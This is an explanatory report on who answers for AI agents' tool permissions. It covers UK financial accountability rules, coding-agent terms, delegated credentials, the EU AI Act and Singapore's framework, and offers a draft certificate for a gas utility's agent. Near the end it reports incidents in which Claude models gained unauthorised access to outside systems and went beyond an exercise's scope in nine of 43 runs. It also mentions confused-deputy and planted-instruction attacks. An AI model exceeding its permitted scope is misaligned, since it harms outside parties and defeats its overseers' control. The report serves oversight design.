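The regulators have a good case for keeping the rules general. AI is spreading into lending, claims, complaints and almost everything else a financial firm does, so a single manager for AI would either duplicate other managers' responsibilities or give them an excuse to avoid those responsibilities. Addleshaw Goddard doubts that a manager could escape responsibility now by pointing to colleagues in charge of technology or risk. A detailed rulebook would also go out of date quickly. Mills reported that none of the responses to his review argued for changing the accountability model, and he valued the model as a check on firms that would otherwise treat fines as a cost of growing fast.

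Firms mostly accept this, but they want to know in advance how much checking is enough. TheCityUK, an industry body, reports in its evidence, *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, that its members wanted clarity on particular uses of AI but disagreed on what the FCA should do. Some liked the idea of non-binding worked scenarios, while others thought the FCA should clarify only where there was evidence of a problem.

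Addleshaw Goddard illustrates the uncertainty with an example. A senior manager approves an AI tool that decides customers' cases. The tool did well in a pilot, and the manager knows it will sometimes behave unexpectedly, which nobody can fully prevent. Decisions that used to take a month now take two days. In 95% of cases the result is the same as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and customers suffer serious harm. The law firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but it calls the matter "arguable" under the present rules.

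Much of this criticism comes from law firms, which sell advice on the rules they find unclear. Still, a manager worried about a fine most wants to know the minimum the rules require, and that is hard to infer from an example of what one firm did well. But if the rules set a fixed minimum, firms would be tempted to do no more, even for an agent that could empty an account.

### A harmful tool call at a bank

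The argument is a little different for an agent's permission policy than for AI in general. Suppose a bank has an agent that looks for fraud on current accounts. It can read transactions, message customers and freeze accounts. The policy lets it freeze an account for up to 48 hours without approval, and a fraud analyst must approve anything longer. The policy doesn't limit how many accounts the agent may freeze in a day.

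One Friday evening a supermarket chain changes the name that appears on its card payments. The agent mistakes the new name for fraud and freezes 3,000 accounts before anyone notices on Saturday afternoon. Some customers miss their rent because of these freezes, each of which the policy allowed.

The FCA would first have to establish that the bank had broken a rule, most likely the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA would then check the statements of responsibilities and would probably find several managers who could be accountable, namely the head of retail banking, the chief operations officer and the chief risk officer. Each might have to explain a different part of the failure.

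No enforcement standard exists specifically for agents, but Addleshaw Goddard infers from older cases about computer systems that a manager should have considered a tool's purpose, what it depends on, how staff tested and approved it, and how well it works in use. The head of retail banking would therefore need records showing why the bank let an agent freeze accounts at all, whether the tests included a burst of false alarms, who approved the policy, and what reports the manager received afterwards. The FCA would also want to know why it took until Saturday afternoon. Mills wanted firms to monitor AI in use as well as check it before launch, and an alarm on the number of freezes per hour would have cost little.

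None of this clearly requires the manager to have read the policy. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that the regime has never required senior managers to perform every activity personally. They are consultants at PA Consulting, but the delegation rule supports their point. A head of retail banking cannot read every procedure in the department, and a regulator would not expect them to.

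Suppose two senior managers each approve the launch of an AI agent that can freeze customer accounts, and neither reads the policy. One asks beforehand how many accounts the agent can freeze before a person has to step in. Her team says there is no limit, so she tells them to add one, and they report back that it works in tests. On the night of the incident, the wrapper fails to apply the limit. She still has a good defence, because she found the danger and took a sensible step against it. The other manager approves the launch after seeing "human oversight" promised on a slide, and would struggle to explain what that oversight consisted of. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) identifies an enforcement risk where a board or senior management cannot explain how key AI tools operate or are controlled.

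So to show that they took reasonable steps, a senior manager probably wouldn't need to have read the policy, but would need to have known roughly the worst thing it allowed. This is much less than responsible charge would require of an engineer.

Firms' complaint about opaque models also has less force for tool permissions. A bank that buys a model may have no practical way to examine it, as Addleshaw Goddard says, but the bank writes the permission policy itself, in rules that a non-specialist can follow. The manager in Addleshaw Goddard's example could not have removed the tool's 5% failure rate, but could have decided whether the tool would act in those cases or only recommend. Mills suggested more automation for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and stronger human controls where an action is high in value or matters a lot to the customer. The first description fits freezing one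 account for an hour fairly well, but not freezing 3,000 over a weekend.

Somebody at the bank still has to go through the policy rule by rule and notice that a limit is missing. The regulators approve the head of retail banking as fit to run a department, but that doesn't guarantee that he or she is good at this kind of review. The person who is good at it probably works two or three levels down.

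### The people who approve trading algorithms

The regime does cover the person who approves one kind of software: trading algorithms, which are programs that decide how to place orders on a market. *Resilience of trading systems*, a chapter of the UK's rules on algorithmic trading, requires someone designated by the firm's senior management to authorise every new algorithm and every substantial update. The FCA classes this approval as a certification function, so the approver needs a certificate of fitness from the firm unless they are already a senior manager. People who decide whether an algorithm complies with the rules, including those who decide based on tests, also need a certificate.

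This is the closest existing parallel to a certifier of an agent's tools, because a known person must approve each individual algorithm before the firm may deploy it. The FCA applies the same requirement to algorithms that a firm buys from someone else, so the approver, unlike an engineer in responsible charge, need not have supervised the work.

When several people sign an approval, each for a different aspect, the FCA treats them all as having given it. If people at different levels sign for the same aspect, only the most senior counts. But both count if the firm's procedures don't require the senior person to review the junior's decision in detail, so the senior person can't avoid responsibility by reading less. This rule would have been useful for the managers who signed off in the Merrimack Valley.

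According to the PRA's *Testing and deployment*, a firm should treat any variation of an algorithm as a new algorithm, with its own tests and approval. A competent team that did not help develop the code should run the tests and document any material difference between the test and live environments. If the bank applied this to its fraud agent, even a change from 48 hours to 72 would need a new test. That might be excessive for a small change, but it would stop small changes from adding up to a policy very different from the one someone had approved.

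Trading firms do not always manage this well. In August 2025 the FCA reported on ten of them. *UK Watchdog Puts Algo Trading Firms’ Risk Controls Under the Microscope* (Kirui, 2025) describes some progress since 2018, but also remaining weaknesses in compliance expertise, testing and deployment. The FCA's sample was small and its review had no comparison group without such rules, so it can't show whether certifying the approvers helped.

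The bank's fraud agent does not trade, so nobody needs a certificate just to approve its permissions. The head of the fraud department might hold one as the manager of a significant business unit, but it would cover running the department. Automation can even remove the need for a certificate. For some jobs dealing with clients, the FCA excludes people who exercise no significant discretion, judgement or technical skill. The FCA says in its guidance that this is likely to exclude a role that is "simple or largely automated". An employee who used to decide on trades for clients and now carries out an agent's instructions might no longer need a certificate, and the person who wrote the agent's rules might never have needed one.

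### Taking certification out of statute

The government now plans to remove the certification part from the Financial Services and Markets Act. It and the regulators have promised to halve the regime's administrative burden.

The first changes came from the regulators and needed no new law. According to the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), firms have been able since 24 April 2026 to issue certificates by email and to include the yearly assessment in staff appraisals. Since 10 July they no longer have to certify the same person for overlapping roles, which the FCA expected to remove about 15% of certified roles. Firms must still keep full records of senior managers' responsibilities, but they have up to six months to tell the regulator about changes, so after an accident like the one at the bank, the regulator's copy might name the previous person in charge.

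The larger change, taking certification out of the statute, depends on Parliament. HM Treasury received 58 responses to its consultation, and a significant majority favoured the change. Large firms described thousands of individual assessments a year that took up the time of line managers and compliance staff without clear benefit. Several respondents called the certificate a formality that added little to what firms already recorded. A small minority argued that certification supported a culture of accountability below the senior managers and that standards might become uneven without it, particularly at smaller firms. Most respondents were firms and trade bodies that bear the cost of the regime, so such a large majority is not surprising.

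The Financial Services and Markets Bill, introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May, would repeal the requirement to assess and certify these employees. It would also drop the statutory requirement for statements of responsibilities and let regulators accept notification alone for some senior appointments. In each case the regulators could write their own replacement rules. Simmons & Simmons thought in July that certification could face anything from abolition to a lighter version without the annual exercise. The firm expected the bill to become law by the end of 2026 but warned that political changes could delay it.

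The repeal matters here because certification comes closer than any other part of the regime to testing whether the people who make detailed decisions are competent to make them. The test is not demanding, since each firm judges its own staff and there is no equivalent of an engineers' licensing board. The complaint that certification has become a formality is believable, because an annual statement that someone is still fit for a job reveals little about any decision they made that year.

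Many respondents wanted any replacement to focus on high-risk roles, and approving what an automated system may do would be a sensible role to include. Without a replacement, the trading rules would still require a designated person to authorise each algorithm, but the firm would no longer have to certify that person as fit to do so.

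## Who answers for an agent's tools today

Most companies outside finance have no one who answers for their agents the way a senior manager does at a bank. Responsibility for what an agent does with its tools depends mainly on the provider's terms of service, the software's settings, and whatever law applies to AI. The terms generally make the user responsible for checking the agent's work. Neither the EU's AI Act nor Singapore's framework for agents requires a named person to approve an agent's tools before the agent uses them.

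### Terms of service for coding agents

The most detailed evidence is about agents that write software. Farrag and Saber compared these agents' product documentation, which describes what an agent can do and which approvals it needs, with the legal terms, which allocate responsibility for what it produces. They archived 121 items, mostly as they stood in August 2026. These covered four coding agents (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code), the controls that the code-hosting site GitHub offers for any agent's work, and 18 policy documents from seven providers.

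Farrag and Saber followed a piece of work through nine events and looked for information on five dimensions of accountability at each one. Someone assigns a task, the agent makes a plan that a person may have to approve, and the agent writes the code. The agent then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the code to a project. Automated checks run, and someone reviews the change, approves it, merges it and deploys it.

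| Dimension | Question | When someone approves a change by Copilot's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who may do this? | Neither the agent nor the person who gave it the task |
| Execution | Who did it, and under whose name? | Another person |
| Verification | Who has to check, and does the software wait for them? | The agent cannot approve its own work; a project can also require approvals before a merge |
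| Consequence | Do the terms make the provider or the user responsible for the output? | The user |
| Record | What evidence remains? | A log entry showing that someone submitted a review |

The providers' terms mostly make the user responsible. Under GitHub's terms for individuals, users must review, test and validate an AI feature's output before using it. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, leaves its commercial customers to evaluate whether outputs suit their purpose. Replit disclaims responsibility for accuracy but does not explicitly require users to check it.

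None of the terms divides this responsibility among the nine events, and five of the events, including review and merging, do not appear in any of the 18 documents. Under the terms, a company answers for bad code, but they do not specify who should have stopped the code or when. The "user" is usually the company, so the terms do not identify any individual within it. GitHub's terms do make a person responsible for one kind of non-human actor, the machine account. A human must set up the account and accept the terms for it, and its owner is ultimately responsible for what it does. The owner is responsible because they own the account, even if they never looked at its permissions.

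Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues on theoretical grounds that responsibility belongs on the user's side, because anyone who is free to refuse an offer is responsible for accepting it. An agent does not have to follow the language model's suggestion or call a particular tool, so in his view its owner is ultimately responsible for what the agent does. He adds that the user, by agreeing to the tool's terms, accepts the risk of using it, except for serious bugs.

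This is one author's theory rather than a statement of the law. It works well for a company that tested several tools and chose one, but less well for an employee who clicked "accept" to get on with a task. Burgess observes that people often agree to such terms with little thought and then forget them. The wrapper that sent 205 to a controller expecting pounds per square inch presumably had a serious bug, so under his exception the gas utility and its supplier could still argue over who was responsible. What either company owes to people in the street depends on product liability and other general law, because those people never agreed to the terms.

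### Compulsory checks and human checks

Governance frameworks often rank oversight on a single scale, from a person who approves everything to a person who approves nothing. Farrag and Saber found a Cursor product that did not fit this scale, so they asked separately whether the software refuses to continue until a check has taken place and whether a person does the checking.

| | A person checks | Software checks |
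|---|---|---|
| Work stops until the check is done | GitHub asks someone to approve automated workflows on Copilot's pull requests before they run | Cursor's agent approves changes below a chosen level of risk |
| Work can continue without the check | Claude Code's documentation advises users to review changes before merging | Cursor's Bugbot looks for bugs in every pull request |

A compulsory human check may still achieve little. By default, GitHub holds back the workflows until someone with the right access clicks a button. That person is supposed to review the code first, but the software can enforce only the click, so they can approve the workflows without reading the code.

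The company using an agent can choose whether many of the agent's compulsory checks apply. Farrag and Saber listed 15 such checks, and the vendors' own documentation describes 13 of them as checks that someone can turn on, turn off or get permission to bypass. For nine of the 15, the default was at least partly unstated, so Farrag and Saber had to infer it. A company may therefore not know which checks it has until someone looks through the settings. Whoever chooses those settings is writing part of the permission policy, perhaps without realizing it.

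Cursor's PR Routing & Approval, the product that prompted the two questions, scores the risk of a proposed change and can approve the change if the score is below a limit the customer sets. It withholds approval if an AI reviewer has found problems that need a person's attention, and Cursor warns that the product does not replace a full code review. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion from the service, but this product does some of that evaluation itself.

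A separate clause, on a feature that runs code without manual review, makes the user solely responsible for the effects, including for having suitable safeguards, testing and monitoring. Neither clause mentions an agent that approves changes. Farrag and Saber do not consider this a contradiction, because a user can delegate a task and remain responsible for it. They object that the record does not show whether a person or the software made the judgement. If the approved change later breaks something, the customer is responsible for an evaluation that no person may have carried out.

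GitHub's documentation describes an agent that writes code and opens pull requests, but its terms for AI features describe a service that receives input and returns output. Its terms for large customers use the word "agent" only for agents that the customer builds or installs from someone else's template. Individual users have an explicit duty to check output, but Farrag and Saber found no such duty for large customers, who are the most likely to run many agents, in the three documents they searched.

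General law may still impose a duty to check on large customers, even though the clause is missing. GitHub's agreement also refers to Microsoft product terms that Farrag and Saber did not collect. The two companies' products have since become more similar. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced that administrators could let Copilot's code review approve changes, though the option is off by default.

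### No record of the user's check

Farrag and Saber found nothing in the documentation that would record whether the user had done the checks the terms require. GitHub's audit log shows that someone submitted a review, but not whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented on it, and it keeps these entries for 180 days. The pull request itself normally displays an approval for as long as the project keeps it, which partly makes up for the log's limits. Neither the log nor the pull request shows what the reviewer examined.

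A person's name in the record may not mean that the person acted. Copilot's agent is listed as the author of its code, with the person who assigned the task as co-author. Claude Code can reply to reviewers from its user's account, with only a label in the text identifying the agent as the writer. An investigator who didn't know these conventions could easily blame the wrong party.

A closer search may disprove some of these findings. Farrag and Saber originally made eight claims that something was missing from the documentation, and later readers refuted five. The finding about the user's check was not one of the eight, but it is the same kind of claim, and Farrag and Saber suggest judging it with that failure rate in mind. Their reading of Cursor also relies heavily on a single page of documentation.

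A bigger limitation is that the study examined only documents, so it can't show what teams actually do. A team may keep careful notes of its reviews without a vendor telling it to, or may ignore every check it has switched on. The study also covered only coding agents. Programmers usually work in systems that keep old versions of their code and track who changed what, so an agent that sends emails or makes payments may well leave a poorer record.

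### Credentials, owners and individual calls

Engineers have developed several ways to tie an agent's actions to a person. One is a delegated credential, a digital token that gives an agent some of a person's permissions, usually for a limited time. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes an example from Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company that uses an agent to run its payroll.

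Before each monthly payroll run, Terminal 3's human resources director issues the agent a credential that covers only that run. It specifies which employees' records the agent can access, the rates for government contributions, the limits on expense claims, and the maximum total for the bank transfer, which is the sum of base salaries plus a margin.

This arrangement, one of those in use in 2026, is close to a signed permission policy because a named person sets the agent's limits in advance and the authorisation expires. If the director's signing key is secure, the credential proves that the director granted those permissions, but not that granting them was wise. If the director meant to allow a margin of 5% but typed 50%, the signature would still be valid, and the agent could overpay the staff by far more than anyone intended.

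IMDA recommends that people not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves, and that organisations record these grants. This limit is sensible but does little to restrain someone who already has wide access. An engineer who can adjust every regulator in the gas network could give an agent control of all of them when it needs only twelve.

An ownership record links an agent to whoever is supposed to answer for it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-layer identity for agents: a fingerprint of the model and its origin, a layer that tracks how the agent behaves over time, a cryptographic identity, and a delegation record that ties the agent's actions to a human for a limited period. The aim is to stop owners from disowning an agent after it causes harm, and to detect when someone has secretly replaced its model.

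Their security proofs assume, among other things, that ordinary cryptography works, and they don't cover stolen employee credentials. Even if everything works, the record proves only who accepted responsibility for the agent and for how long. The owner might never have read the agent's permission policy. An ownership record may not even lead to a person, because IMDA would accept a link to a department or a supervising agent as well as to a human user. If the link goes to a department, someone still has to work out who in the department made the decision.

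A credential can also identify a run of an agent instead of a person, which is less useful. Cursor gives its cloud agents tokens that expire after five minutes and can be verified by outside services. According to Farrag and Saber, each token identifies one run, but any program within that run that can reach the token service can obtain one. A service that receives a token can be fairly sure where the request came from, but it can't tell whether anyone considered the request before it was sent.

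Authorisation at each call is stricter because it checks whether the specific action is allowed. Surapani and colleagues distinguish this from authentication, which only establishes who is making the request. They trace authority from a human user through the deployer, the main agent and any sub-agents to the tool. An agent with a genuine credential can still lack the authority for a specific request.

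The gas utility could have this problem if a trainee may read sensors but not change pressures. The trainee asks the agent to raise regulator 7 by 4 kPa. The agent has a valid credential for the set-point tool and the change is small enough to need no approval, so a check of the agent's permissions alone would allow it. Security researchers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning an intermediary that uses its own powers for someone who does not have them. Checking the trainee's permissions as well would block the call.

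Surapani and colleagues also want the check to consider where an instruction came from, so that text like the planted calendar invitation does not gain the user's authority. They found few documented systems that could reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards. The main gaps were in enforcing rules when a tool is called and in limiting the combined effect of separate calls.

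A record of authorisation at each call can prove that an action complied with the rules in force at the time, but not that the rules were good. Without the utility's daily limit, for example, the record would show eight small overnight rises as authorised changes. Rhodes and Kang have proposed a more elaborate "proof of execution", which would let an outsider verify that an agent stayed within agreed limits, but Farrag and Saber note that it would not show whether the limits were well chosen.

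### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act comes closer to requiring a competent individual. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for AI providers, and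 were still developing the others.

Some agents may avoid the duties for longer. The rules generally cover a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore install an agent in November 2027 and have no duty under Article 26 until it made such a change. Agents often get new models and tools, so companies and regulators could often disagree about which changes are significant. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

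The gas utility's agent would probably be high-risk if the utility were in the EU. Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of gas. The July regulation excludes systems used only for things like automation, convenience or performance optimisation where safety is not involved, but it includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Because the agent can change the pressure in a gas main, the utility would struggle to argue that it merely keeps customers' heating on and that relief valves prevent disasters. Coding agents, by contrast, are not a high-risk category in themselves.

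Even for a high-risk system, the Act does not require anyone to sign off on its tools. A deployer must choose suitable people to oversee the agent, but someone else may have set its permissions before they took up the job. They would arguably still need to know those permissions, because under Article 14, overseers should be able to understand a system's limitations and intervene. A duty engineer who did not know that the agent could change pressures could hardly do either. The Commission must publish guidelines on both articles, which could settle how much an overseer needs to know.

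The July regulation also requires the provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies tools for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. This agreement would help anyone who had to assess a commercial wrapper. But the rule exempts tools made publicly available under a free and open-source licence, so a provider could download an open-source wrapper without any promise of help from its developer.

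All deployers, whether or not their systems are high-risk, must already take measures to support AI literacy among staff who operate AI systems. Legislators weakened this duty in July, and companies no longer have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". A company can comply by offering appropriate training, even if nobody who took it could review a permission policy.

### Singapore's framework

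Singapore's advice on agents' tools is more specific but not compulsory. The government launched its framework at Davos in January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as guidance. IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

Singapore's framework recommends giving each agent only the tools and data it needs, and enforcing those limits in software instead of relying on instructions to the model. It advises organisations to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making payments or permanently deleting data, and to decide before deployment whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A US authorizing official makes a similar decision about a federal computer system, but Singapore's framework assigns the decision to the organisation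 and doesn't require any particular person to sign.

IMDA suggests dividing responsibility among teams. Senior leaders would define what agents may be used for and which data they can access, product teams would design and test them, and security teams would set basic protections. One of its case studies describes how the accounting and consulting firm PwC did this in Singapore for agents that draft sections of internal reports.

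At PwC, a "use case owner" is accountable for using the system responsibly and making sure people oversee it. A technology risk team advises on controls for tools and access rights, and the developers choose and configure the tools. The people who use the system's drafts review and approve them. This seems reasonable for drafts, since a person reads each one before anyone relies on it. If an agent could make payments, though, it would matter more whether the use case owner had understood the tools or had left them to the risk team and the developers.

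Dayos, a company that automates office work, set its agent's limits by type of task. It scored each kind of IT request by how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not touch the remaining 10%, which include changes to security and permissions. Barring the agent from changing permissions is especially sensible, because an agent that could change them could undo every other limit.

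With Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, a company can end up with a permission policy that nobody planned. By default, CodeBuddy asks the user before it runs a command on the computer. The approval is permanent for that project or command, although the software may ask again if a later command looks suspicious. It also asks the user to confirm that they trust a newly connected server that offers tools. Organisations can set their own default permissions for each project. If they don't, whichever developer first needs a tool decides whether to approve it, and an approval given for one task can remain in force for the rest of the project.

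## What a certificate for an agent's tools would cover

A certifier can state which software and rules they examined, which tests the tools passed and which limits the code enforces. Because the model may respond differently to the same situation tomorrow, nobody can truthfully promise that an agent will behave well. A useful certificate would therefore consist mostly of details that others could check, plus one professional judgement that the tools are fit for a stated use.

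### A draft for the gas utility

This draft covers the agent that adjusts pressure in the gas utility's northern district. Like the utility, all the details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | The certifier judges the wrappers and permission policy below fit for the permitted use. The certifier does not vouch for the model's judgement. |
| Wrappers | Sensor reader 2.3.1, work-order drafter 1.8.0, set-point writer 4.1.2 |
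| Permission policy | Version 7, with six rules and a list of twelve regulators |
| Model and settings | The supplier's release of 3 September 2026, operating instructions version 12, no web access |
| Fingerprint | 9c41…e07b, calculated from the three entries above |
| Permitted use | Holding pressure steady in the northern district, except while a crew is working on a main or after a report of a leak |
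| Limits enforced by code | Set points stay between 180 and 220 kPa. Without the duty engineer's approval, no single change exceeds 5 kPa, and changes to one regulator total at most 10 kPa in any 24 hours. |
| Tests | The units were right at all twelve stations. The software refused all 500 forbidden calls. A network simulation showed safe pressures with all twelve regulators 10 kPa above normal, and again with all of them 10 kPa below. In 300 simulated main breaks, the agent wrongly raised the pressure six times. |
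| Known limits | The agent can mistake a broken main for high demand. No test covered false sensor readings. |
| Evidence | The certifier read the set-point writer's code and watched the station tests, but relied on suppliers' test reports for the other two wrappers. |
| Conditions | A duty engineer is on shift. The control room switches off the set-point writer before work on a main or after a leak report, reviews the log weekly, and reports incidents to the certifier within a day. |
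| Validity | 1 December 2026 to 31 May 2027, unless a listed change voids the certificate sooner |
| Signature | Name, licence number and date |

The evidence entry matters because the certifier did not supervise the people who wrote the wrappers. A Qualified Person releasing medicines could rely on a supplier's test report instead of supervising the work, given good grounds for trusting the report, but an engineer in responsible charge could not. If the sensor reader proves faulty, a licensing board can ask whether the certifier had good grounds for trusting the report.

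The draft is also more exact than the policy it covers. Rule 4 limits the changes to a regulator in a day, and the draft applies that limit to any 24-hour period. If the software instead resets its count at midnight, the agent could raise a regulator from 200 to 210 kPa just before midnight and to 220 kPa just after, without asking anyone. The certifier therefore has to find out how the code counts a day.

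The exclusion for work on a main is weaker because none of the six rules enforces it, so someone in the control room has to remember to switch the tool off. If they forget, an agent monitoring a sensor on an isolated main could respond to the falling pressure as the regulators did in the Merrimack Valley. A careful certifier might refuse to sign until the utility had linked the tool to its work-order system, so that an open job on a main automatically blocked pressure changes.

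### Tools that are dangerous together

An agent that can both look up salaries and send email can leak the payroll. The salary tool may be safe in an agent that cannot send anything outside the company, and the email tool may be safe in an agent with no access to private records, so a certifier who tests each tool separately would not find this problem.

The number of tool combinations grows quickly. With n tools there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 tools make 190 pairs, and adding one more tool creates another 20. Checking 190 pairs at ten minutes each would take about four working days. Order can matter too, since an agent that sends an email before looking up a salary can't leak the salary in that email. If order counts and tools can repeat, 20 tools make 8,000 sequences of three calls.

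Most pairs of tools need little attention, so a certifier can sort the tools by what they do with information and concentrate on a few groups. Suppose that six of the 20 tools read confidential data, four bring in text written by outsiders, five send information out or change something, and the other five only calculate. Confidential data can leak through 6 × 5 = 30 pairs, and an outsider's text can trigger an action through 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The certifier would then look closely at 50 pairs instead of 190.

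Sorting tools this way takes some care because a tool can belong to two groups. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an email inbox, which an agent reads like any other data source but which may also contain messages strangers wrote to manipulate the agent. A tool placed in the wrong group would not get the close review.

Blocking a group of combinations in code is often better than testing them one by one. For example, once an agent has read a confidential record, the software could require approval for anything the agent tries to send out during the rest of that task. This single rule covers all 30 leaking pairs, and it would still work if the utility added another database. But it also interrupts harmless work, such as emailing a colleague about something unrelated, so staff will probably want exceptions, and each exception needs its own review.

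The gas utility's agent has only three tools and therefore three pairs. Its main problem is repeated use of one tool. Rule 4 limits each regulator separately, so the agent could raise all twelve by 10 kPa in a day without approval. Each change would be small, but the whole district would run at a higher pressure. Surapani and colleagues call a limit on such combined effects an aggregation bound, and it is the one they single out as unmet among their seven requirements for authorising agents. The draft addresses this risk by simulating the extreme case. If the simulation had shown unsafe pressures, the policy would have needed a seventh rule limiting the total change across the district.

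One of the three pairs also deserves attention because the agent could draft a work order to close a valve and, while a crew acts on it, raise the pressure nearby by 4 kPa. A dispatcher sees the work order, but nobody needs to approve the pressure change. Each safeguard works as intended, but no single person sees both actions.

### Changes that void the certificate

A certificate covers what the certifier examined, and software changes often. The utility therefore needs a way to detect changes and a rule for deciding which ones matter.

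For detection, it can use a fingerprint of the configuration. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. If someone changes a single character of the file, the string comes out completely different. The utility hashes each wrapper, the policy, the model's identifier and the settings, and then hashes the results together:

F = h( h(wrappers) ‖ h(policy) ‖ h(model) ‖ h(settings) )

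Here h is the hash function and ‖ means placing strings end to end. The certificate contains F. Before each call, the software that enforces the policy recalculates F from what is installed and refuses the call if the two values differ. If the utility also keeps the four separate hashes, it can see at once which part has changed.

*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which Erik P submitted as an individual to a Financial Stability Board consultation, proposes such a system. An agent would need a credential tied to a fingerprint of its model, surrounding software, tool list and settings. The credential would also contain the permitted types of action, start and end dates, a way to check whether it had been withdrawn, and the names of the responsible parties. Any change to the agent's configuration would invalidate the credential. Each action would produce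 a signed receipt identifying the credential in force, so an investigator could later find the one that covered a particular action.

It seems better to list the kinds of change in advance and say what each one requires than to void the certificate after any change. Voiding it every time would mean that nobody has to decide whether a change is minor, and the PRA takes a similar approach to trading algorithms. But software suppliers issue fixes often, and some are urgent. If every fix switches off the set-point tool until someone signs again, control room staff will press the certifier to sign quickly, and a certificate based on a careful review may be replaced by one signed without any review.

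| Change | Effect on the certificate | How the utility finds out |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the set-point writer, even a bug fix | Void until the wrapper passes the unit and refusal tests again | Fingerprint |
| New tool or looser limit | Void until the certifier has reviewed the new combinations | Fingerprint |
| New model or operating instructions | No pressure changes until the agent repeats the simulated main breaks; the wrapper tests still stand | Fingerprint, if the supplier gives each release its own name |
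| Reworded tool description | Same as for a new model, because the model reads descriptions to choose a tool | Fingerprint |
| New controller at a station | Void for that regulator | Notice from the maintenance crew |
| New main in the district | Void until the utility updates and reruns the network simulation | The utility's own construction records |

Such a list avoids disputes over which changes to a system are "significant", a question the EU's AI Act leaves open to argument. It also reduces the work of switching to a new model, since the certifier does not have to check the unit conversion again.

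Even a tighter limit can cause harm. If someone responds to a scare by cutting the largest change the agent can make without approval from 5 kPa to 1 kPa, the agent may be unable to keep up with demand on a cold night when the duty engineer is too busy to approve larger changes. The certificate could include one or two pre-approved stricter settings, each with its own fingerprint, so that staff can switch to them quickly.

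The utility also has to decide what happens when the fingerprints don't match. Erik P suggests that the software should refuse payments and other irreversible actions. For physical equipment, it should disable the agent's ability to move things but keep its monitoring running, and the refusal must not cause a dangerous shutdown. In the northern district, the regulators would stay at their last set points, the agent would keep reading sensors, and the duty engineer would take over control of the pressure.

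The bottom rows of the table show changes that fingerprints can miss. A new controller that expects pounds per square inch leaves every file on the utility's computers unchanged. When a model runs on its supplier's computers, the utility can hash the model's name but not the model itself, so it depends on the supplier to change the name whenever it changes the model. The utility can require this by contract, and it can repeat a fixed set of test questions every week to check whether the answers shift.

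A fingerprint can also match a configuration that was wrong from the start. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic at first searched about 141,000 records of tests that it believed could have had internet access, but the fourth incident was in a set it had missed. A certifier should therefore check "no web access" by trying to reach an outside address from the agent's own computer and confirming that the attempt fails, rather than relying on a settings file.

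Certificates have expiry dates in case something changes and nobody notices. The draft expires after six months, partly because its simulations used winter demand and the district will need different pressures in summer.

### Limits and failure rates

The same model under the same policy may behave well in one run and badly in another. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a security exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, ran 43 times with Claude Mythos 5. In nine of those runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

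That is a failure rate of 21%. A certifier who had run the exercise five times would have had about a 31% chance (0.79⁵) of seeing no failures. Even 43 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The rate is also specific to the conditions of that test, in which the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and the model ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases.

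Anthropic runs each of its evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times to measure average performance and catch rare behaviour, according to a Korean summary by Park (2026), *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*. As a rule of thumb, if an agent completes n independent runs without failing, one can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/n. So 300 clean runs would support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, but no number of clean runs would support a claim that it is zero.

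The draft gives a failure rate for the agent's judgement, based on six wrong decisions in 300 simulated main breaks. The true rate is probably between 1% and 4%. If the district has five breaks a year, the agent would misjudge one roughly every five to twenty years. The utility's managers can weigh that risk, provided the simulated breaks resemble real ones. A statement that the agent "responds appropriately to main breaks" would give them no error rate to weigh, and a single error would make it false.

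Limits enforced by code, by contrast, do not depend on how well the agent reasons. If the code works, the agent cannot set a regulator to 230 kPa through the wrapper. The code needs testing because Owotogbe and colleagues found that some tool software accepts a setting and then ignores it. The certifier should list a limit as enforced only after someone has tried to break it.

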